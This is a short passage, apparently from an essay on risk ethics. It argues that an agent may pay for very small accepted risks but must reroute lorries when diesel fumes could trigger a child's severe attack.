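Yet a ban on every risk of death would close every road, because any lorry might hit someone. A more workable rule would allow payment for very small risks that people understand and accept, and require the system to remove larger ones. If the child's doctor says that diesel fumes could cause a severe attack, the agent should not offer payment, and the lorries should take another street.
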